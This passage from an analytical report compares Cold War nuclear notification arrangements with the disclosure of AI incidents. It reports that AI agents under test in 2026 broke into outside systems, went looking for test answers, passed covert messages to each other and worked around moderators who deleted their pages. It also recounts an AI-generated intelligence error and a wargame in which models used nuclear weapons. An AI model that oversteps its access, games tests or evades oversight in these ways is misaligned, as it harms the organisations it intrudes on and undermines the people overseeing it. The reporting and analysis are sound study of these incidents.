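A government has to send only what it knows at the time, and it can give an assumed cause, but it must send updates until the emergency ends. Each state also names a contact point staffed at all hours.

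Under these terms the Soviet Union would have had to notify its neighbours by Sunday afternoon. But, as under the 1971 accident agreement, the government that had the accident decides whether it must report the accident, and there are no penalties for failing to do so. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there had released it. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even if the scientists were right, Russia could have argued that the duty to notify did not apply.

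The treaty's list of facilities covers reactors, fuel plants, waste, transport and isotopes, but not nuclear weapons. Governments may choose to report accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would. The 1971 agreement between the superpowers already covered nuclear weapons.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The superpowers had a hotline for their leaders but no office whose daily job was to exchange notices. A working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed one in 1983. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the group also wanted the two sides to use the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the centres' narrower final role, but CIA reports from the negotiations show that the Soviet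 delegation insisted the centres handle only nuclear matters (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

The agreement of 15 September 1987, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference* (1988), set up one centre in each capital under its own government's control. The centres opened in April 1988 with a fax link over two satellite circuits, one American-supported and one Soviet. Both sides used the same model of terminal, and each wrote in its own language, as on the hotline. A separate text line let the operators coordinate before sending a document. The two governments agreed on the scope and format of every type of notice, and either could also send other messages as a goodwill gesture.

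The American centre is a round-the-clock watch office in the State Department. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff it, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). A Reagan directive, released by the Reagan Library, also asked the Pentagon to provide a senior military officer as deputy to the staff director. The Soviet Union put its centre in the Ministry of Defence.

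According to the Federation of American Scientists, traffic grew from 1,800 messages under two agreements in 1988 to 15,000 under about 20 agreements in 1997, by which time the American centre also dealt with many other countries. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow exchanged 2,207 notices in 2017 and 2,073 in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Operators at both ends also test the line every two hours, or more than 4,000 times a year.

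Most of these messages are routine, which helps in three ways. Like the hotline's hourly tests, they expose faults when there is no crisis. Staff can send them without asking a minister because the two governments have already approved the format. Because the usual messages look alike, an unusual one stands out. On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and to say that it was "not directed at Russia".

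Zhukov and Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, believe the centres have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but they acknowledge there is little public evidence of cause and effect. The number of messages doesn't show who read them or whether anyone would otherwise have misread a missile test. Relations were unusually good on the day of the 2001 case, as President Vladimir Putin telephoned President George W. Bush to offer help. The stronger argument for the centres is that they kept working in 2022, when relations were very bad.

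### Rules for launches, exercises and troops

The 1971 agreement required notice of only some missile launches. In May 1988 the superpowers extended the duty to every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, so no official has to judge whether a launch might alarm anyone. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice, through the risk reduction centres, of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down.

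The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), between the United States and the Soviet Union, requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers. It would not have covered a headquarters exercise like Able Archer.

A third agreement, on dangerous military activities, applied to soldiers and pilots operating near each other. The chiefs of the two armed forces signed it in June 1989. It named four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting operations in areas both sides had marked for special caution, and interfering harmfully with military command networks. The forces on the spot were to make contact over agreed radio frequencies, stop the dangerous activity and settle the matter without force.

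The rule on command networks is useful for thinking about software. Troops who detected harmful interference could tell the other side if they believed its forces were the source. The other side then had to check and, if its own activity was the cause, stop it quickly. Neither side had to prove or admit intent before acting. But the rule assumes that the victim can guess whom to call and the other side can find the cause and switch it off.

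### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII flew north and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. Norway had told more than 30 countries, including Russia, about the launch. According to a Russian newspaper account, Norway's notice gave the launch site but not the exact time, which depended on the weather.

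Norway's notice of the 1995 launch reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but not the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the reasons are still unknown. The 1988 launch agreement did not help, because it covered American and Soviet military missiles, not Norwegian research rockets.

The rocket looked to the crews like a Trident, an American nuclear missile launched from submarines. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that its path suggested a warhead was meant to explode high in the atmosphere, which could blind Russia's radars ahead of a larger attack. A single missile therefore did not seem as clearly harmless as the five on Petrov's screen had in 1983.

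Accounts differ on how the alarm moved up the chain of command. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, radar operators reported an unidentified missile to a general on duty, who decided to alert the highest levels. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system, including the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike. In both accounts, the alarm ended within minutes, when officers saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Sokov adds that the alert reportedly did not reach the crews at missile bases.

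Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) describes the argument that followed. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The American arms control expert Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's officers probably advised him to launch.

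Podvig, whose research also plays down the danger of the Soviet Cold War alarms, rated this one 3 out of 10. He thinks the alarm probably got no further than the early-warning army's command centre, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russian procedures, like the Soviet ones, did not call for a launch in response to a single missile.

The Russian government had reasons to exaggerate. Its army was doing badly in Chechnya, and within two days a Moscow newspaper suggested that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russian power. The early-warning forces were also resisting a merger with the missile forces and had reason to show their worth. But Podvig relies on how the system was supposed to work and on conversations with insiders. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years after the event, notes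 that the authorities had never officially disclosed the details.

On this evidence, the alarm was real, but there was probably little danger of a launch. Pry's claim depends heavily on a politician's account of his own role, and relations with the United States were good enough in 1995 to make a surprise attack very unlikely. The same lost notice would have been more dangerous in a crisis. Some of the later fear came from a suspicion that Russia had a "dead hand" system that could launch missiles automatically. In PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Sokov found little hard evidence for this suspicion.

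Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999 and again notified Russia beforehand. The Russian missile forces announced the same day that they had detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The notice may have reached the right people this time, or the crews may have remembered the 1995 launch.

### The joint warning centre that never opened

Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed in September 1998 to share data from their early-warning systems. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed the plan for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) put the cost at $7 million and the completion date at June 2001. The center was modelled on a temporary one in Colorado, where the two militaries had guarded against false alarms caused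 by computer faults as the year 2000 began.

The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) describes how the new centre would have worked. When either country's satellites or radars detected a launch, its officers would report the time, place, direction and general type of missile, and the expected point and time of impact if known. They would report in near real time if possible, without revealing which sensor had supplied the data. The exchange would start with the two countries' own long-range missiles and space rockets. Launches by other countries, such as Norway's in 1995, would be covered only from the third phase.

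Such a centre could help most with third-country launches, since neither side would have much reason to lie about them. It would help less if Russian officers suspected an American attack, because they would be asking the suspected attackers for reassurance. But a colleague in the same room could at least explain a test or an odd radar track before it caused an alarm.

Article 9 of the memorandum postponed the question of taxes and customs duties, and Article 15 barred construction until the governments had agreed who would pay for any damage. Three years after the 1998 agreement, a Pentagon official told a Washington seminar that both issues were holding up the project, according to Fox News. Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction.

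A 2006 deal on liability for another joint project offered a way to settle the same issue for the centre, but by then a larger dispute had begun over a US plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Russian officials told Arms Control Today in 2007 (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*) that they would not want to reveal sensitive details of their warning system if the United States went ahead. The Obama administration tried to revive the centre, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described as "never built due to liability and tax issues". The memorandum's original ten-year term ended in June 2010, before any centre was built.

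Disputes over taxes and liability explain the first years of delay better than they explain the whole failure. The two governments could have settled a tax bill on a $7 million building if they had badly wanted the centre, but neither treated it as urgent. The delay left the project vulnerable to the later dispute over Poland.

### What still operates in 2026

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices on its own until June of that year, hoping to bring Russia back. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a while, but Washington declined. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries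 as living without arms control.

Russia and the United States still exchange notices of missile launches. On 22 August 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia still sends them to the United States on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but Moscow had little reason to invent cooperation with Washington in a statement that criticised an American initiative. The report does not name the 1988 agreement, but its description fits. It is less clear whether the two sides still exchange notices of bomber exercises, although the agreement covering those has no end date.

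Launch notices probably outlasted the treaty because they benefit the country that sends them. A government that tests a missile does not want its rival to mistake the test for an attack, and it reveals little by naming a date and a target area that ships and aircraft must avoid anyway.

### What makes notice work

A good trigger for notification leaves the embarrassed government little to decide. Any launch of a listed missile triggers the 1988 rule, whereas under the 1986 convention, a government must judge the effects of its own accident. Ortega's proposal for AI is meant to settle that judgment in advance. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write down why the model poses no threat to national security. It would then have 24 hours to tell its own government about any event that weakened that case. This would cover near misses as well as disasters, but a rival government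 would need a simpler test that doesn't depend on a company's confidential document.

A fixed format prevents arguments over whether a notice was good enough. In July 2026 a missile fired from a Chinese submarine landed in the Pacific about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. China had warned several countries and restricted ships and aircraft around the test area, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). A month later 41 governments, including the United States and Norway, complained that recent Pacific tests had come without sufficient notice and detail. In their statement, as published by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, they asked every country to give at least 24 hours' notice of such launches.

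The notice must also reach the person who will see the event. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Norway's message would have got through in 1995 if it had gone to the Russian risk reduction centre, which was inside the Ministry of Defence. That is plausible, but someone at the centre would still have had to pass it to the radar crews. A sender could guard against a failure at that step by asking for confirmation from the warning crews as well as from the office that received the message.

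Practice is the only way to find such a gap before an emergency. It requires governments to let junior officials exchange messages with a rival every day without asking permission. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect this to be difficult for China, where senior officials are used to supervising such contacts constantly.

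## How an AI error can be misread as a hostile act

In 1995 Russian radar crews misread a real rocket launched by Norway. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot.

### The report on the Chinese ship

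Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September 2026. Schuler's (2026) *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* summarises how the error arose. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

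The people who received the report believed it enough to act. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely "only just before the planned operation", according to the passage of CNN's article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

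The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times reported that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, also gave no immediate comment. If the report came from the Pacific command, as three senators later wrote, it passed from one regional headquarters to another, so the officers planning the boarding may have had no easy way to ask the analyst how the report was made.

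One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the episode could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to respond with force, the fighting would have had to spread, and one side would have had to use nuclear weapons.

An earlier case suggests that a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic quarrel. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the two governments argued, and inspectors in a Saudi port then found no such chemicals. American intelligence had evidently misjudged the cargo, with no AI involved. Washington refused to apologise and Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The two governments had time to agree on an inspection, however. An armed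 boarding during a war would have given Beijing almost no time to respond, and a single death on the ship could have made it much harder for either side to back down.

The three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate the case. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their statement did not independently establish what had happened. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning false information that a model presents as fact. They said strong standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors, particularly if it might prompt action against a nuclear-armed adversary. Brezhnev had asked for the same perfection in missile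 warning, but nobody has achieved it in either field, so a more realistic aim is to find the errors before aircraft take off.

### Why the error was hard to see

Erratic numbers on the screens helped American officers recognise the false alarm of June 1980. But a language model produces its wrong answers in the same way as its right ones, so a wrong answer usually reads just as smoothly. The report on the Chinese ship had also passed through AI a second time, which gave it the layout of an ordinary intelligence report. According to Schuler, this apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional.

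The text also did not show where the claim came from. Readers tend to trust a cargo report more when it draws on intercepted signals than when it draws on a shipping website. When a chatbot blends the two, they cannot tell whether the important sentence is based on the intercept, the website or neither. KGB headquarters had the same problem with the unsourced reports it received under Operation RYAN.

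Nobody knew how often the chatbot would be wrong about a ship's manifest, either. By contrast, the warning centres of 1979 and 1980 logged thousands of conferences, so investigators could count how often a routine detection turned into something more serious. A developer might know how often a model answers a standard set of questions correctly, but the model could do much worse on an obscure shipment described in abbreviations and part numbers.

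Asking the same chatbot to check its answer would add little. Suppose an analyst gives its report about a cargo a 50% chance of being true. If the chatbot always confirms a true report but also confirms a false one 90% of the time, its confirmation raises that probability to only about 53%. A customs record that always confirms a true report but confirms a false one only 10% of the time would raise it to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show why a second opinion has to come from a source that does not share the first one's faults. The second type of sensor in missile warning was useful for the same reason.

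People can also check a machine's work less carefully when it writes well. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Some relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that the default behaviour of a popular chatbot made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These findings make it less reassuring that a person was involved at every stage, though they don't prove that the analyst behaved this way.

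The officials who examined the underlying intelligence found the mistake, so the evidence needed to catch it was already available. A rule that each claim in a report must link to the original item, with any AI-written passage marked, would have let a reader do the same check much earlier. It would also have taken time, which the Pentagon has been trying to save. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to using AI. The department still has principles requiring its AI to be traceable and reliable, but CNN found that military organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

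### Taking a malfunction for an attack

In the ship case, the state that used the AI made the mistake, and its rival might have suffered for it. A victim can also make a mistake, by taking the result of a malfunction in another country's AI for a deliberate attack.

Suppose an American company's model gets out of a test environment and into the control system of a Chinese electricity company. This is now plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The Chinese engineers would find stolen passwords, new accounts and commands that nobody on their staff had given. An intrusion ordered by the American military would leave much the same evidence.

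Attribution involves two questions here, and technical evidence mainly helps with the first, where the activity came from. Even that can take a long time to answer, because an intruder can work through rented servers or hijacked computers in other countries. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into a series of American military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq, which was reasonable given the timing. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

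The victim also has to judge what the people behind the system intended. The suspect holds most of the evidence, which is in the instructions they gave the system and in its internal logs. A victim can sometimes infer intent from behaviour. For example, an intruder that searches for the switches controlling a city's power supply looks more hostile than one that copies files at random. But an AI system can pursue a harmless assignment by harmful means, so even purposeful behaviour is weak evidence that a government wanted the result.

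Knowing which model was involved may not help much in identifying who used it. Shortly before the ship story appeared, Anthropic said that it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who had used its Claude models to collect information on American naval forces. According to Schuler, the actor used Claude to help build software for tracking ships from public data and to research weaknesses in their satellite communications equipment. People on the other side of a war with the United States were thus using an American model. An engineer who found traces of the same model in a Chinese network could not conclude that Americans were using it, let alone their government.

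AI companies' ties to the military make an innocent explanation harder to believe. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Pentagon has made agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to use their technology on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". If a model from one of these companies damaged a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have grounds to wonder whether the company had been testing a weapon for the Pentagon, even if the American government truthfully said that it had ordered nothing.

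The American government might not know at first what had happened. Chernobyl's managers reported on the first day that their reactor was intact, and an AI company's engineers could be just as wrong about what their system had done. A confident early denial that turned out to be false would do more damage than admitting that the facts were still unclear. But a real attacker could also claim that its AI had malfunctioned, so the victim cannot simply accept that explanation.

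### What a notice is worth

The value of an explanation depends on how much more often an innocent government would send it than a guilty one. Bayes' rule gives the calculation in a convenient form if the probabilities are written as odds:

odds of attack after the notice = odds before × P(notice | attack) ÷ P(notice | accident)

Suppose the victim of an intrusion considers an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose also that governments send a notice telling the victim it was an accident after 80% of accidents and, because attackers sometimes lie, after 40% of attacks. Since a notice is twice as likely after an accident, receiving one lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 33%, which few leaders would find reassuring.

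Some notices could come with shutdown records the victim can check, such as logs of what the system did and when its operators stopped it. If governments send a notice with such records after 60% of accidents but only 6% of attacks, receiving one cuts the odds of an attack to 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. The table also covers the other messages the victim might receive, and a crisis in which an attack already seemed 90% likely.

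| What the suspected government sends | After accidents | After attacks | Chance of attack, starting at 50% | Chance of attack, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any notice, before the victim knows whether it includes records | 80% | 40% | 33% | 82% |
| A notice with checkable records | 60% | 6% | 9% | 47% |
| A notice without them | 20% | 34% | 63% | 94% |
| Nothing | 20% | 60% | 75% | 96% |

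*Illustrative figures, rounded to whole percentages.*

In this example, a notice without records increases suspicion. Most innocent governments supply records, so one that sends none looks more like an attacker. An innocent government that had lost its logs, or needed another day to collect them, would be suspected unfairly. If it only needed time, it could reduce the suspicion by saying in its first message when the records would follow.

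In a crisis, the victim starts out much more suspicious, so even a notice with good records leaves the chance of attack at almost one in two. The table's percentages hold only if the victim judges the evidence calmly and knows roughly how often attackers lie. Nobody has the data to estimate those rates for AI incidents, so the exact percentages matter much less than the comparison between messages that are easy for an attacker to send and those that are hard.

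Shutdown records are useful only if a guilty government would find them hard to fake or would lose something by handing them over. A message that the activity has stopped proves little, because an attacker can pause after getting what it wanted. A full list of the computers the AI system entered is more convincing, especially if it includes some the victim had not yet discovered, because an attacker who sent it would be giving up its own access. The victim could check the list against its own logs and use it to repair the damage sooner.

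Innocent governments also have reasons to hesitate to share records. The records might expose a company's trade secrets, reveal a security flaw that other hackers could use, or show that the company had been careless. Lawyers may advise against sending them. The example therefore assumes that innocent governments supply records after only 60% of accidents.

When Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline in 1967 that American aircraft had not joined Israel's attack, it helped that the Soviets could check the claim. Their navy was already watching the American carriers, so Kosygin did not need to trust him. A government explaining an AI incident will often have to supply the evidence itself, because its rival cannot watch what happens inside a company's data centre.

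### Whether an AI would have launched in 1983

Some writers worry more about AI inside the warning system than about incidents between companies. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, discussed the false alarm of September 1983 in *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* (2025). He argues that Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet satellite warning false partly on instinct, and that an AI trained on Cold War doctrine might have treated the five reported missiles as an attack and launched in return.

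The argument is right that much depended on judgment that no rule required. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that analysts need "gut feeling" to spot rare exceptions, and that AI can discourage it. A second machine that treated the Soviet warning computer's output as fact would have added no protection.

How an AI would have responded in Petrov's place depends on which doctrine it had learned. An AI that exactly followed the Soviet procedures Podvig describes would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. An AI trained on the part of Soviet doctrine that favoured striking first might have been more dangerous. An AI trained on a broad range of strategic writing could have reached the same conclusion as Petrov for the same reason, since strategists on both sides commonly expected a first strike to be large.

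Giving a modern language model the 1983 data would not show whether it can recognise a false alarm. Petrov's story is so well known that it is almost certainly in the model's training data, so the model could give the right answer by recognising the case. A fair test would need many kinds of invented alarms, including some that signal real attacks but look odd. If every alarm were false, a model that dismissed them all would get a perfect score.

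The AI's authority also matters. If it can fire missiles, a single error could cause a launch. If it only advises an officer, the officer can overrule it, but research on cognitive surrender suggests that people might not do so as often as they should.

Biddle argues from the ship case that people are the more urgent danger. The chatbot misled the US military "under direct human supervision" while public debate focused on AI systems that might turn against humanity. A similar dispute followed an American strike on an Iranian elementary school earlier in 2026 that killed more than 150 people. Critics quickly blamed AI, but Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Six months later, the senators' letter cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated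 map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. Human error and AI failure can both occur in one strike, since people decide how often to update a map and whether to check it before firing.

The Cold War also supports this view. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the missile sites and invade the island without any computer advising them to do so. People have also stopped these events, as Petrov did and as officials did when they reopened the file on the Chinese ship.

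The evidence so far supports Biddle's view of where the danger now lies. The ship case is the best-documented example of an AI error bringing two nuclear powers close to a clash, and people made every decision to act in it. The Brookings argument is weaker as history than as a warning about design, because it concerns an authority that the Soviet Union never gave a machine. But the two dangers overlap, because people would probably not have made those decisions about the Chinese ship without the chatbot's mistake.

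### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they have authority to use nuclear weapons. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

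In 95% of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way.

In 86% of the games, at least one action went further than the model had intended, so opponents repeatedly had to respond to moves that made the other side look more aggressive than it meant to be. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A missile alarm also sets a deadline, so a model that seemed cautious in tests without one could behave differently with ten minutes left.

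The nuclear figures do not predict what a government would do. The models were playing a game about a severe crisis. They had no citizens to protect and no generals or allies to object, and they may have treated nuclear weapons as one more move. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rare outcomes, and developers have since released several newer generations of models. The 86% figure does not show how often real orders go wrong, because how often actions overshot depended on the rules of the game as well as on the models.

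The simulation also leaves out the human officials who would receive a model's advice and might reject it. To test an AI incident more realistically, researchers could show experienced officials an intrusion of uncertain origin, giving one group no notice, another a notice without records, and a third a notice with records. They could then compare what share of each group chose to retaliate and replace the invented percentages in the table with measured ones.

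## How companies and governments disclosed the AI break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models being tested at four American companies broke into other people's computer systems. No developer had intended this. Each company then had to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail, as a government would have to after an AI incident that reached a rival.

The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Most were taking tests of hacking skill, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

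### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 11 July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut them out two days later and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Two days later an internal alert led its security staff to the agents. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating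 the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Smalley and Greig (2026) write in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI waited five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its part. OpenAI says that it did not know of its part for most of those days, and that it confirmed it about a day after finding out.

OpenAI had less excuse for being unaware. In late May, some of its staff had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a test in which agents were again passing messages, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After a more serious compromise of its own research systems in early July, OpenAI closed the gaps it had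 found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. In a letter of 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) criticised OpenAI for apparently failing to detect and disrupt the activity in real time.

The public learned of these warnings late. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention what staff had seen in May and June. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The full timeline came out on 26 August, with one affected company still identified only as "Organization 1".

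OpenAI was also slightly wrong when it first believed it had stopped the models. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. A government that had passed that report to a rival on 23 July would have had to correct it six days later.

OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose another case. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site. Outside researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the timing.

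### The Australian government websites

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched records of earlier training and testing for similar behaviour and found that its models had entered Australian government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the main case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, an agent told to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, dates the break-in to 18 July, probably a mistake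 for 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It emailed a notice about a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch had likewise reached the right government but not the people who most needed it.

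Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September, after talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and that emailing a generic address was unacceptable. The released messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had waited in order to investigate and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The treaty that followed Chernobyl avoids this problem by letting governments report an assumed cause first and correct it later. OpenAI could have offered Australian officials a technical briefing in August. The event was difficult to explain, and officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until they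 received that briefing on 22 September.

According to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), the activity also involved the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI judged the institute's case too minor to disclose under its own standard, because the model's activity looked like ordinary public access. It later reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

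### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reported that it began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. On 27 July Anthropic told the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the models had been using. It told the public on 30 July.

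By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it also signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. Anthropic has not named the organisations whose systems its models entered in the first three cases.

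Outside testers also had incidents. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI described incidents with its own models in tests run by the institute and by Irregular. The institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, even though they had run the test themselves, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

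Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

The best-documented cases compare as follows:

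| Case | Break-in | Who found it | Notice to the victim | Public announcement | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The early warnings, until August; the name of one affected company |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister | Its preliminary findings, for four weeks |
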